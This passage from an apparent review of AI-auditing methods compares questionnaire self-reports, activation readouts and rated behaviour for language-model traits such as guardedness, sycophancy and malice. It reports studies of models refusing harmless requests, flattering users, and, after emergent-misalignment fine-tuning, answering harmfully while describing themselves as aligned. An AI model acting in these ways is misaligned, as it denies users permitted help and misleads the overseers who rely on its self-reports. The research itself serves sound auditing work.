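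Two other studies had similar results. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models both questionnaires and behavioural tasks and reached the conclusion in their title. Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, had 22 models rate themselves on 464 pairs of opposite traits and found that the models' ratings of themselves as precise and kind fit poorly with their hallucinations and sycophancy. The second study is weaker evidence, since a model can be precise most of the time and sometimes invent a fact.

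### A questionnaire written for language models

Human personality vocabulary may miss the ways language models differ from each other. Contreras (2026) tested this explanation in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by writing 300 new items about things chatbots do, such as agreeing too readily, refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Of these, 240 are statements to rate from 1 to 5, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". The other 60 describe a scenario and offer four possible responses. The 25 models, from 17 developers, answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

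Contreras then used factor analysis to find groups among the 240 statements whose scores rise and fall together. He settled on five groups and kept the 100 statements that clearly belonged to one of them. The result is excellent by the usual standards of reliability. Cronbach's alpha is at least 0.93 for every group, and the two halves of the runs produced nearly identical groups. The groups also mostly survived when he removed each developer's models in turn, although the verbosity group changed a lot without OpenAI's models.

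To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 everyday prompts, four for each trait, and collected five responses to each prompt from every model. Three judge models rated the 2,500 responses, though none rated responses from its own company's models, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

| Trait | A high scorer's self-description | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
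| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user, engages | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | Stays in scope, withholds judgment | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Original, confident, opinionated | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

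The average correlation between self-reports and people's ratings is 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. People's ratings were more reliable for guardedness than for any other trait and agreed best with the judges on it, so the models evidently differ in caution in ways that others can see. Their self-reports don't reflect these differences. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick also described itself as a little less guarded than average, but people rated it nearly two standard deviations above average.

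Verbosity is a partial exception, although its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity was only weakly related to how many words a model wrote (0.12), so an auditor interested in length would do better to count the words. It was more closely related to how often the model offered to do something further (0.35).

Replacing the human vocabulary therefore didn't fix the problem. The rating-scale format could still be part of it, since Contreras deliberately left that unchanged. When he compared the rated statements with scenario items on the same subjects, the two rankings of the models were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. A model's self-description apparently depends heavily on how the question is asked, which is a problem even before the answers are compared with behaviour. The sample is also small for comparing models. Contreras estimates that reliably confirming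 a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models.

### How far to trust the ratings

A low correlation can also be the fault of the ratings. People who rated the same response often disagreed, and even after averaging a median of 37 ratings per model, the reliability of the human scores was only 0.31 for deference and verbosity and 0.62 for guardedness. Noise of this kind puts a ceiling on the correlation that anyone could observe:

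highest observable correlation = √(reliability of self-report × reliability of ratings).

Dividing each observed correlation by its ceiling estimates the correlation that perfectly reliable measures would show. For verbosity, the observed correlation is 0.40 and the ceiling is about 0.56, which gives 0.71. The other four traits give values between −0.18 and 0.26. Noise can explain most of the shortfall for verbosity but very little of it for the other four.

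The correction doesn't help if the prompts give models too little opportunity to show a trait. People rated every response on all five traits, so four fifths of the guardedness ratings come from prompts meant to bring out other traits. On the four prompts designed for guardedness, the correlation between these ratings and self-report rises from −0.14 to 0.35. For responsiveness, using only the four prompts designed for it lowers the correlation from 0.18 to −0.42. These subsets are too small to trust, and people's responsiveness ratings on those four prompts had a reliability of about zero. But the changes of sign are a good reason not to put much weight on any single trait's result.

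Ratings from judge models can also be misleading. Self-reported responsiveness correlates at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's, although the judges and people agree with each other at 0.59. A researcher who had only the judges' ratings would have concluded that the questionnaire works quite well for this trait. Adjusting for length, formatting and exclamation marks didn't remove the agreement between judges and self-reports. Contreras suggests that training may have given all of these models a similar idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like.

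The evidence for this bias is suggestive at best. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 has a p-value of 0.042, without correction for having five traits to choose from. If one shared trait explained all three measures, the correlation between self-reports and people should be at least the product of the other two correlations, about 0.3. The observed 0.18 is lower, but with 25 models the shortfall could be due to chance. An earlier version of the study made a stronger claim, but Contreras had forgotten to reverse some items when calculating the scores. Correcting this weakened the responsiveness result and removed a positive correlation for guardedness.

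The judges' bias is much clearer on verbosity. Their ratings correlate at 0.87 with the number of words in the response, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings, so the judges were mostly rating length. They also agreed poorly with each other on deference (average correlation 0.32), which is the closest of the five traits to sycophancy and the one on which judges and people agreed least. These weaknesses matter for readouts too, because researchers usually rely on judge models to build and check trait directions.

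### When self-reports do predict behaviour

Kocielnik and colleagues, several of whom had worked on *The Personality Illusion*, suspected that its test was too hard because it used broad questions and separate conversations for the questionnaire and the tasks. They therefore wrote items based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, which predicts people's behaviour from their attitudes, perceived social pressure, sense of control and intentions. The items specify the exact behaviour in the task, such as "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". In people, stated intentions like this correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

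The study tested 11 models under 54 conditions each, with the questionnaire and the task either in the same conversation or in separate ones. The last column of the table shows the correlation between a model's behaviour in the two arrangements.

| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Consistency of behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
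| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The best Big Five trait reached no more than 0.07 on honesty, sycophancy or risk-taking, even within one conversation. Specific questions do clearly better, but only the column for separate conversations matters to an auditor, because ordinary users don't start by giving the model a questionnaire. Across separate conversations, self-reports are useless for predicting sycophancy. The earlier 0.47 seems to come mostly from the questionnaire influencing the model, since Kocielnik and colleagues found that models tend to adopt whatever policy they have just been asked about.

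Questionnaire answers match behaviour best on honesty, but much of that success comes from a few models. Across all four tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations. The correlation for Qwen3 235B, which had stood out in the earlier study, fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

Kocielnik and colleagues count the negative correlation for implicit bias as a success for their theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. This reading is generous, since an auditor who took the answers at face value would conclude that the model was least biased under the conditions where it was most biased. The correlations also describe changes within one model, as in Han and colleagues' study, so they don't show that specific questions would rank different models correctly.

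Serapio-García and colleagues provide the other main defence of questionnaires, having found good reliability and agreement between inventories in larger instruction-tuned models. According to Contreras, the 2025 journal version of their work covers 18 models and also shows that prompts assigning a personality change the text a model writes in the expected way. Han and colleagues found that an agreeable persona leaves sycophancy unchanged, but both findings could be true, since a model could easily sound friendlier without changing its answers to moral dilemmas. Kocielnik and colleagues also found that personas made self-reports more consistent between conversations without making them better at predicting behaviour. When the prompt supplies the personality, the questionnaire answers and the text can agree simply because both follow the prompt. Such agreement reveals little about whether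 the questionnaire would predict the same model's behaviour without a persona.

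## Studies that compare readouts, self-reports and rated behaviour

A model's questionnaire answers are usually a poor guide to its behaviour, so an auditor with access to its activations will want to know whether a readout is a better one. Few studies have measured the same model in more than one way. Of these, some follow a model through a conversation, others change its instructions, and a few compare one model with another. Agreement between measures is weaker evidence when researchers change the instructions, because every measure may simply reflect the prompt.

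### Self-ratings and readouts in the same conversation

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tested whether a model's rating of its own state matches a readout of that state. They chose four passing states (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity), so their results don't transfer directly to lasting traits such as malice. Eight instruction-tuned models, ranging from 1 to 27 billion parameters, each had 100 ten-turn conversations with another model playing the user. Sixty topics were everyday ones, such as planning a move on a tight budget, and the researchers wrote the other 40 to bring out a particular state.

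They built the directions, which they call probes, with a version of the contrastive recipe. For wellbeing, one system prompt told the model to be sad and the other to be happy. They checked the directions without using any self-ratings. When they steered the model both ways along a direction, a separate judge model picked out the response steered to be happier (or more interested, focused or impulsive) 63% to 97% of the time, depending on the model and state. Telling a model mid-conversation to sound happier or sadder also raised or lowered the readout to match. The readouts evidently track the state a model expresses in its writing, at least when the difference is large.

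After every response, Martorell and Bianchi copied the conversation and added a question to the copy, such as how happy the model was "right now, from 0 to 9". The real conversation continued without the question, so it couldn't influence later turns. They took the readout at two points:

- **Before the question**, averaged over the response the model had just written. This is the state that the rating is supposed to describe.
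- **After the question**, at the token where the model starts its answer.

The table shows averages over the eight models. The associations are calculated after removing the general trend over the conversation. They are in standard deviations of the rating per standard deviation of the readout, so you can read them roughly like correlations.

| State | Association with readout before question | Association with readout after question | Change in self-rating over ten turns (points) | Change in readout over ten turns (SD) |
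| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wellbeing | 0.11 | 0.33 | +0.70 | −0.63 |
| Interest | 0.02 | 0.27 | +0.86 | −0.51 |
| Focus | 0.03 | 0.09 | +0.46 | −0.33 |
| Impulsivity | 0.03 | 0.09 | +0.30 | +0.64 |

Four states in eight models make 32 cases. The rating had a significant positive association with the earlier readout in 13 of them and with the later readout in 19. In the significant cases, the earlier readout explained an average of 2.0% of the variance in the rating (a correlation of about 0.14), and the later readout explained 13.6% (about 0.37). Averaging only over significant cases inflates both percentages, which fall to 1.0% and 8.4% over all 32 cases.

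In the last two columns, the models rated themselves as happier, more interested and more focused as the conversations went on, while all three readouts fell. An auditor monitoring a long conversation would usually have drawn opposite conclusions from the self-ratings and the readouts about which way the model was changing.

Asking the question also shifted the readout by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the start of the model's next ordinary reply. A question about the length of the previous response shifted it just as far, and the medians for all six questions that Martorell and Bianchi tried were between 2.8 and 3.1. These shifts don't show that the questions made the models unhappy, because every question demanded a single digit, and the start of a one-digit answer may produce very different activations from the start of a helpful paragraph.

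Agreement may also be better after the question because the later readout partly represents the rating the model is about to give, as Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge. That readout comes from the same computation that produces the digit. The question about length provides some support for this explanation, because the readout after it was just as displaced but was barely associated with the happiness rating (0.07). An auditor who takes a readout while the model is filling in a questionnaire will probably overestimate how well the questionnaire reflects the model's state at other times.

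Steering can test whether the state affects the rating. When Martorell and Bianchi steered throughout the conversation, including both the question and the answer, the rating moved significantly in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 cases and in the opposite direction in two. The average change was between 0.9 and 2.1 points. Some of this change may be an effect that any disturbance would have. In the two models where they also tried 20 random directions, the intended direction had a larger effect than all 20 in only four of eight cases.

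They also varied which part of the text they steered, in one model with 3 billion parameters. Steering only the response before the question moved its readout by 9 to 16 standard deviations, yet the model's rating changed by at most 0.05 points. Steering only from the question onwards produced most or all of the full effect. This is the study's strongest evidence that the rating doesn't describe the earlier state, though it comes from only one small model.

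The ratings also have poor discriminant validity. A rating was most strongly associated with the readout of its own state in only 9 of the 32 cases, compared with 8 expected if the labels were shuffled. In Llama 3.1 8B, the happiness rating was much more strongly associated with the interest readout (0.77) than with the wellbeing readout (0.10). The models' ratings of themselves were also nearly as closely related to their ratings of the user as to their ratings of "the assistant". The similarity between two directions explained only about 3% of the variation in these cross-associations, so overlapping directions don't account for the poor discriminant validity.

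Martorell and Bianchi list several limits. All conversations were in English with a simulated user, each state had only one main wording, and the models couldn't reason before answering. They compressed the models to save memory, which could affect both measures. The readouts may also capture the emotion expressed in the text rather than a separate internal state. The study compares each model only with itself, so it doesn't show whether the two measures would rank different models in the same order. Larger models did no better within the range tested, which went up to 27 billion parameters, but the largest models in use are much bigger.

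### Putting a readout on the judge's scale

A projection has no natural units, which makes it awkward to compare with a questionnaire score. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, convert it to a scale from 0 to 100. They ask the model questions under three instructions, one to show the trait, one to avoid it and one that is neutral. A judge model rates the responses to the first two instructions, and these average ratings become the ends of the scale. The activations then determine where the neutral responses fall between them:

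weight = (n · v) / (v · v)

score = low rating + weight × (high rating − low rating)

Here v is the average activation under the trait-showing instruction minus the average under the trait-avoiding one, and n is the neutral average minus the trait-avoiding one. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the malicious group's average was (4, 3) and the other group's was (1, −1). If the neutral average is (2, 1), then v is (3, 4), n is (1, 2), and the weight is 11/25, or 0.44. Suppose the judge gave the malicious responses 85 on average and the others 5. The score is

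5 + 0.44 × (85 − 5) = 40.2.

Ma and colleagues compared this score with two inventories and with a judge's ratings of open-ended answers. They repeated each method with ten sets of reworded or replaced questions. The results below are for Qwen-2.5-7B, and ± marks the standard deviation across the ten sets.

| Method | Extraversion | Neuroticism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50-item IPIP questionnaire | 47.5 ± 10.5 | 45.0 ± 18.1 |
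| 120-item IPIP-NEO | 66.7 ± 12.8 | 38.5 ± 9.0 |
| Judge ratings of open-ended answers | 58.8 ± 15.3 | 28.8 ± 2.9 |
| Interpolated readout | 42.9 ± 2.5 | 36.5 ± 0.8 |

The interpolated readout was the most stable. Changing the role-play instructions instead of the questions gave almost the same averages and the same ordering of standard deviations for these two traits. However, the readout's advantage was tiny for agreeableness, where its standard deviation was 0.68, compared with 0.69 for the judge's ratings.

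Low variation shows that a method is reliable in one respect, but not that its scores are right. A method that gave every model a score of 50 would have a standard deviation of zero. The interpolated score could also be stable even if it were wrong. Models told to act out an extreme probably get consistently high or low ratings, which would keep both ends of the scale in place however the researchers phrased the questions.

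The table doesn't show which extraversion score is correct. Scores range from 43 to 67 across the methods, and the two questionnaires differ by 19 points. The judge's ratings of open-ended answers come closest to a behavioural check, and for extraversion they are 16 points above the readout. In Llama-3-8B, the judge rated neuroticism at 12, while the readout gave 32.

Part of the agreement between the readout and the judge is also built in, because the activations determine only the weight and the judge's ratings supply the scale. If a more generous judge had rated the two groups in the example at 15 and 95, the score would have been 50.2 with the same activations. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that judge preferences can affect the absolute scores and say their main claim is lower variation. A related problem arises when a model is bad at acting out a trait, because the judge would give even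 its high group a low rating and the scale would shrink. This would be serious for malice, which some models refuse to act out.

The formula also assumes that ratings rise in a straight line along the direction. Ma and colleagues restrict the weight to between 0 and 1, so a model that is naturally more agreeable than its "be agreeable" responses can't score higher than those responses.

An auditor would want to compare models, which is a harder test than ranking traits within one model. All four methods rank neuroticism lowest and extraversion second lowest in both Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, but most assistants would probably show this pattern, because developers train them to be calm, helpful and pleasant. The methods agree much less about which model has more of a trait. Both questionnaires and the readout score Llama 7 to 10 points higher on extraversion, while the judge scores it 20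 points lower. The readout agrees with the judge about which model is higher on three of the five traits, and with the longer questionnaire on two, which is about as good as guessing. This is weak evidence against the readout, because it comes from only two models and some of the differences are very small.

### Ratings, projections and real choices

Judge ratings are an imperfect measure of behaviour, because a model can sound generous without acting generously. *Persona Vectors in Games* avoids this problem by having a model play economic games and recording both what it says and what it does. In the Dictator Game, for example, the model has $100, decides how much to give another player, and briefly justifies its decision. The researchers tested Qwen 2.5-7B with five instructions encouraging altruism, with five encouraging self-interest, and with no instruction, collecting 50 responses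 per game in each condition. They had GPT-4.1-mini rate the responses for altruism, projected the activations from those responses onto the altruism direction, and extracted the model's decisions.

Altruistic instructions raised the ratings and the projections in all six games, and games with higher-rated responses also tended to have larger projections. This is convergent evidence, but the test was easy because the instructions seem to be the same ones the researchers used to build the direction, and GPT-4.1-mini also selected the responses for building it. The researchers report no correlation coefficient. Ratings and projections with no instruction were close to those with selfish instructions. The model may be selfish by default, or the direction may separate altruistic responses from all others but not selfish ones from neutral ones.

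Steering towards altruism also changed decisions, raising the average gift in the Dictator Game from $15 to as much as $55. The projections of steered responses can't be used to check the readout, because adding the direction automatically raises the projection. Steering away from altruism worked less well. With strong negative steering, the model's offers rose again in two games, and the ratings didn't clearly reflect this increase.

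The model's justifications sometimes changed much more than its decisions. In the Apology Game, it decides how much to pay a player it had caused to lose $100. Strong steering tripled the altruism rating but raised the payment by only 50%, so someone who looked only at the ratings would have greatly overestimated the effect on the payment.

In the Trust Game, the model can send money to a player who has betrayed it before. The money triples, and the other player decides how much to return. Steering towards forgiveness made the model's responses sound more forgiving and raised their ratings, but the model sent less money. The steered model wrote about carefully "rebuilding confidence" and sent around $30. Without steering, it was more likely to discuss the other player's difficulties and the potential profit.

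This is a good example of words and actions diverging, but the amount sent is a poor measure of forgiveness. A player can send a lot out of greed, and a forgiving person might reasonably start with a small amount after a betrayal. The same problem affects the game in which the model chooses between a partner who usually returned a fair share and one who usually kept everything, since choosing the unreliable partner is more reckless than forgiving. Choices are harder to fake than tone, but researchers still need to validate them as measures of the trait.

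### Steering self-reports and choices with the same direction

*Persona Vectors in Games* does not use a questionnaire. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured both their self-reports and their choices. The models played a card game and a balloon game, in which they decided how far to go for a bigger reward at the risk of losing. They also answered two questionnaires. One was the Big Five Inventory, scored for the personality profile of people who take risks, and the other asked directly about willingness to take risks.

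The researchers ran the questionnaires and games in separate conversations. They measured how much each outcome changed between steering forwards and backwards, and counted an effect only if it was far outside the range that random directions produced.

| Source of the direction | Clear effects on self-report | Clear effects on choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Descriptions of risk-taking people or Big Five profiles | 31 of 40 tests | 0 of 40 tests |
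| The model's own choices in a game | Weak and inconsistent | 16 of 16 tests |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 24 of 32 tests | 11 of 16 tests |

The first row matters most for character audits. One of its five directions follows Chen and colleagues' recipe, using bold and cautious personas. Steering with the directions in this row made models describe themselves as bigger risk-takers but didn't reliably make them take more risks, even when the steering was stronger. Task instructions appeared to affect both self-descriptions and choices, but only about a third of their effect on choices remained after the researchers removed superficial cues such as a preference for larger quantities.

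Directions built from the model's own choices may not be a solution either, because they kept only 7% of their effect when the researchers built them in the card game and tested them in the balloon game, or the reverse. Each direction probably reflects how the model plays one game far more than a general willingness to take risks. An auditor therefore can't assume that a direction represents a broad trait just because it changes behaviour in the task used to build it.

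Steering with the altruism direction changed gifts in the Dictator Game, but steering with the risk direction did not change bets in the card game. One likely reason is that the altruism direction came from dilemmas about things like charitable giving, which resemble the Dictator Game, while the risk descriptions never mentioned either game. The form of the answer could also matter, since steering may have more influence when the model writes out its reasons. In the altruism study, the steered model wrote a decision with a justification, whereas Kocielnik and colleagues read the probabilities of the possible answers directly.

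These results concern steering, and a direction that doesn't change behaviour could still be a good readout. To test this, the researchers would need to check whether unsteered models with larger projections also take more risks. The study does show that a model's reported risk-taking can rise while its actual risk-taking falls, or the reverse. When the researchers combined a direction that affects choices with one that affects self-reports, and reversed one of them, the two measures moved opposite ways in 69% to 89% of combinations.

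### How much the measures agree

The table shows these results alongside the main comparison across models from Contreras's questionnaire study. Ma and colleagues don't report rank correlations, but readers can calculate them from the average scores.

| Study | Measures | What varies | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Martorell and Bianchi | Self-rating and earlier readout | Moments in conversations, within each of eight models | 2.0% of variance in significant cases, 1.0% in all |
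| Martorell and Bianchi | Self-rating and later readout | Same | 13.6% of variance in significant cases, 8.4% in all |
| Ma and colleagues | Readout and 120-item questionnaire | Five traits, within each of two models | Rank correlation of 0.9 in both |
| Ma and colleagues | Readout and judge ratings | Five traits, within each of two models | Rank correlations of 1.0 and 0.6 |
| Ma and colleagues | Readout and judge ratings | Two models | Same model higher on three of five traits |
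| *Persona Vectors in Games* | Readout and judge ratings | Instructions and games, within one model | Rise together, no coefficient |
| Kocielnik and colleagues | Self-report and choices | Steering with trait descriptions, within each of four models | Self-report changes in 31 of 40 tests, choices in none |
| Contreras | Self-report and judge ratings | 25 models | Average correlation of 0.13 |

The measures agree most when studies rank traits within a model, but most of that agreement comes from the assistant's general pleasantness. They also agree easily when the instructions given to the model differ greatly. They agree much less on small, natural differences between moments or between models, which are the kind that matter to an auditor comparing an old version of a model with a new one. No study in the table correlates readouts with self-reports or rated behaviour across a large group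 of models.

### Sycophancy and malice

No published study appears to compare projections with inventory scores for sycophancy or malice, the two traits that worry auditors most. Frising and Balcells used a similar method, but they studied the Big Five and built the directions from the questionnaire scores.

*Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) compares the direction for sycophancy with directions for traits from HEXACO, a six-trait model of personality that adds honesty-humility to traits similar to the Big Five. In preliminary results from models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, the sycophancy direction was most similar to the one for extraversion, and was also notably similar to the one for honesty-humility. If this holds up in larger models, an agreeableness questionnaire would be a poor substitute for a test of sycophancy. But an enthusiastic writing style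 could easily make the extraversion and sycophancy directions similar, and the study doesn't yet include experiments that could rule this out.

*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), a study of sycophancy, reports inventory scores for agreeableness but no activation projections. The scores cover 275 role-play personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. The model rates how well 40 statements describe each persona, so the scores are weak evidence of the model's own default behaviour. The near-zero correlation for sycophancy in Kocielnik and colleagues' earlier study of stated intentions is more relevant to that behaviour.

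The closest evidence on malice comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in many other situations. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that how harmful models rated themselves correlated strongly with their measured harmfulness. GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned on bad trivia answers rated their own harmfulness at 0.62 on average, compared with 0.36 for those fine-tuned on bad code. Self-reports did much better here than in any of the Big Five studies, perhaps because the fine-tuning changed the models so much.

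Self-reports don't match behaviour for every kind of training data. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six kinds of bad examples, including risky financial advice and bad medical advice. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and also described themselves as misaligned. Others produced harmful answers but described themselves as aligned AI systems, so a questionnaire would have falsely reassured an auditor. A readout for malice could be very useful in those models, but the study compares only self-reports and behaviour, so it is unknown whether the readout would have matched the models' answers or their descriptions of themselves.

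## Tests of whether a readout measures the trait

Projecting a model's activations onto any direction gives a number, whether or not the direction represents malice, so auditors need evidence of what a malice readout measures before they rely on it.

### Layer

*Steering at the Source* compared persona vectors from different layers and found that they change gradually at first, then sharply at layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B. Readouts from just before and just after the sharp change may therefore measure somewhat different things, even if each uses a direction built at its own layer.

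Researchers who try every layer and report the best one will overstate how well the readout works. If a direction is unrelated to judge ratings, its correlation with them over 100 responses will still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The highest of 30 independent correlations like this would average about 0.2. Neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, so their correlations are not independent and the real inflation is smaller.

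Choosing the layer by a fixed rule lowered Hsu and colleagues' best match between directions and human data from 0.66 to 0.51. The average change across all 14 models was only 0.035, so the highest results fell far more than the rest. *The Steerable Self*, which steered small Llama models along Big Five directions, reports that judge ratings rose by about 25% "at the optimal layer". A figure like this is probably too high unless the researchers used different responses to choose the layer and to calculate the figure.

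The remedy is to choose the layer before looking at the result it will affect. Martorell and Bianchi chose the layer that best separated 40 held-out texts, each written to express one end of a state or the other, before comparing readouts with self-ratings. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* fixes a layer for each trait in advance, using short prompts without trait words. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, tuned their steering method on apathy and humour, then tested it on evil, sycophancy and hallucination. They mostly took their layers from Chen and colleagues, who had studied the same traits, so a little selection bias may remain.

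*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes a way to choose a steering layer without running steering experiments. The model's final step turns the residual stream into scores for possible next tokens. The method applies this step to earlier layers to check how accessible the concept is there. Across 24 pairs of opposed concepts in five models, this predicted which layers would work, with rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.92. The method hasn't been shown to work for broad character traits, which may not correspond to particular next words.

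A good layer for steering can be a bad one for reading. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) tested both in speech models. For a speaker's sex in Whisper, a speech recognition model, reading was most accurate at layer index 9, while steering was most beneficial at 23. The rank correlation between reading accuracy and steering benefit across layers was 0.004. For age in another model, HuBERT, the best layers were next to each other and the correlation was 0.64. Auditors should therefore choose a readout's layer by how well the trait can be read from it.

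### Token position

Averaging over a response works best if the trait affects all the tokens about equally. Heyman and Vandeputte tested this with responses that Llama-3.2-3B had written under an instruction to be sycophantic. They ran the same responses through the model without the instruction and compared the activations. The instruction shifted the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others. They also found that steering worked better when its strength could vary from token to token, with the average trait rating rising from 79 to 91 at the same level of coherence.

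When a trait shows up in only some of a response's tokens, the average projection depends on the response's length. Suppose flattery raises the projection of ten tokens by 3 units each and leaves the others alone. The average rises by 1.5 in a 20-token response but by only 0.3 in a 100-token response. If a new version of a model flattered just as much but wrote longer answers, it would look less sycophantic. Auditors can compare responses of similar length, or report the highest average over any short run of tokens alongside the overall average.

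Reading a single token avoids this problem but gives a noisier measure. When Martorell and Bianchi read the first token of consecutive replies, with no rating question in between, the two readouts had a median correlation of only 0.50. Some of the change between replies may be real, since they studied passing states, but a lasting trait should be more stable.

The tokens in a response also differ in what they are about. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) projected individual tokens onto a direction for refusal. In a refusal to help with hacking, phrases such as "I cannot help" had positive projections, while the phrase describing the hack had a negative one. The average over the response therefore mixes the model's refusal with its description of the hack.

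### Topic and style

A contrastive direction represents everything that differs systematically between the two groups of responses. If the sycophantic responses are also more enthusiastic, the direction will contain some enthusiasm. Suppose it is 0.8 sycophancy and 0.6 enthusiastic style, which gives it a length of one. An enthusiastic response with no sycophancy, (0, 2), projects to

0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.2,

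and a flat response with a lot of sycophancy, (1.5, 0), projects to

0.8 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 0 = 1.2.

The auditor can't use the readout to tell sycophantic responses from ones that are only enthusiastic. Testing on held-out questions won't reveal this problem, because a model told to be sycophantic will probably answer new questions enthusiastically too. Held-out questions mainly guard against directions that depend on the questions used to build them.

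One remedy is to build a style direction from enthusiastic and flat responses that are equally sycophantic, subtract the part of the trait direction that lies along it, and rescale the rest to length one. In the example, this leaves pure sycophancy, (1, 0). But enthusiastic responses are often more sycophantic, so the style direction could easily include some sycophancy. If it is 0.6 sycophancy and 0.8 style, projecting it out and rescaling leaves (0.8, −0.6), so enthusiasm lowers a response's sycophancy score.

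| Response | Original readout | Pure style removed | Contaminated style removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enthusiastic, not sycophantic (0, 2) | 1.2 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Flat, sycophantic (1.5, 0) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Enthusiastic, sycophantic (1.5, 2) | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0 |

With the contaminated correction, the auditor would miss the sycophancy in the last response completely. It is safer to prevent the difference in style when collecting the responses, if possible.

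Matching topics across traits helps keep a direction from picking up the topic instead of the trait. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, built directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 from short stories the model wrote. Every emotion had 12 stories on each of the same 100 topics, so the fear direction couldn't pick up hospitals, for example, just because more of the frightened characters were in one. The researchers also subtracted the average activations across all emotions, which removes what the stories have in common.

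To reduce the remaining unrelated variation, Sofroniew and colleagues found the directions in which activations vary most across emotionally neutral conversations, enough to account for half of the variance, and projected these out of the emotion directions. This made the readouts less erratic from token to token but didn't change the main findings. The researchers acknowledge that some confounds from the stories probably remain.

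They also tested whether the readouts depend on meaning or on particular words. In each prompt, a user says they took some amount of Tylenol for back pain, and only the number of milligrams changes, from a safe dose to a dangerous one. The emotion readouts changed with the dose. An auditor could adapt this test for malice by writing two responses that differ only in whether they advise a charity's treasurer to keep 2% or 90% of the donations. A readout that gives both the same score is probably responding to tone or topic.

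Random directions provide a baseline for any of these tests. If the trait readout correlates with judge ratings at 0.4, the auditor can check how often a random direction correlates as strongly. This test is fairly easy to pass, because activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a random direction mostly misses the high-variance ones. A tougher version is to shuffle the trait labels on the responses, rebuild the direction with the same procedure, and repeat this a few hundred times. The shuffled directions will reflect the main ways the responses differ, such as topic and length, but have no real connection to the trait.

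Shuffling can also show that a procedure produces positive results even when there is no real relationship to find. Hsu and colleagues predicted students' scores from activations, then compared the correlations among the predictions with those among the real scores. A slope of 1 would mean that the two sets of correlations were the same size. The slope in Llama 8B Instruct was 1.96, and it still averaged 0.70 after they shuffled which scores belonged to which person. None of the 100 shuffles reached 1.96, so the activations do contain real information, but comparing the slope with zero rather than 0.70 would overestimate how much.

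### Whose trait it is

A language model has to represent the character of everyone in a text to predict what comes next. A direction for malice may therefore respond to a cruel user, a villain in a story or a criminal in a news article. Averaging activations over the model's own response doesn't fully solve this, because that response may be a summary of the article.

Sofroniew and colleagues give the clearest evidence that a readout can be high without measuring the model's own character, although they studied emotions rather than traits. Their readouts follow whichever emotion is relevant at a given token, and don't persistently track the emotional state of anyone in particular, including the assistant. For example, they wrote a prompt to evoke desperation, in which the user had been unemployed for 18 months and had just received an eviction notice. The readout for desperation was high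 just before the model replied. This doesn't show that the model is disposed to desperation, since the user is the one facing eviction.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) reports that the same study also found separate representations for the current speaker's emotions and the other speaker's. The directions for the current speaker overlap with those from third-person stories. An auditor might therefore be able to build a direction that is more specific to the assistant, but can't assume that the usual method produces one. Contrastive prompts tell the model to play a malicious character, so the resulting direction could partly represent playing a villain on request.

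An auditor can vary the malice of a response and its subject separately to check which one a malice readout tracks. The auditor could collect kind responses about cruelty, such as careful advice to a victim of fraud, and malicious responses about pleasant subjects, such as a cheerful recipe that deliberately ignores the user's allergy. The readout should be higher for the recipe than for the advice. The auditor can also compare a villain's speech that a user asked for with equally nasty text that nobody asked for. If the readout is the same for both, it measures malicious text, and the auditor has to work out separately whether the model was only following instructions.

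### Overlap between traits

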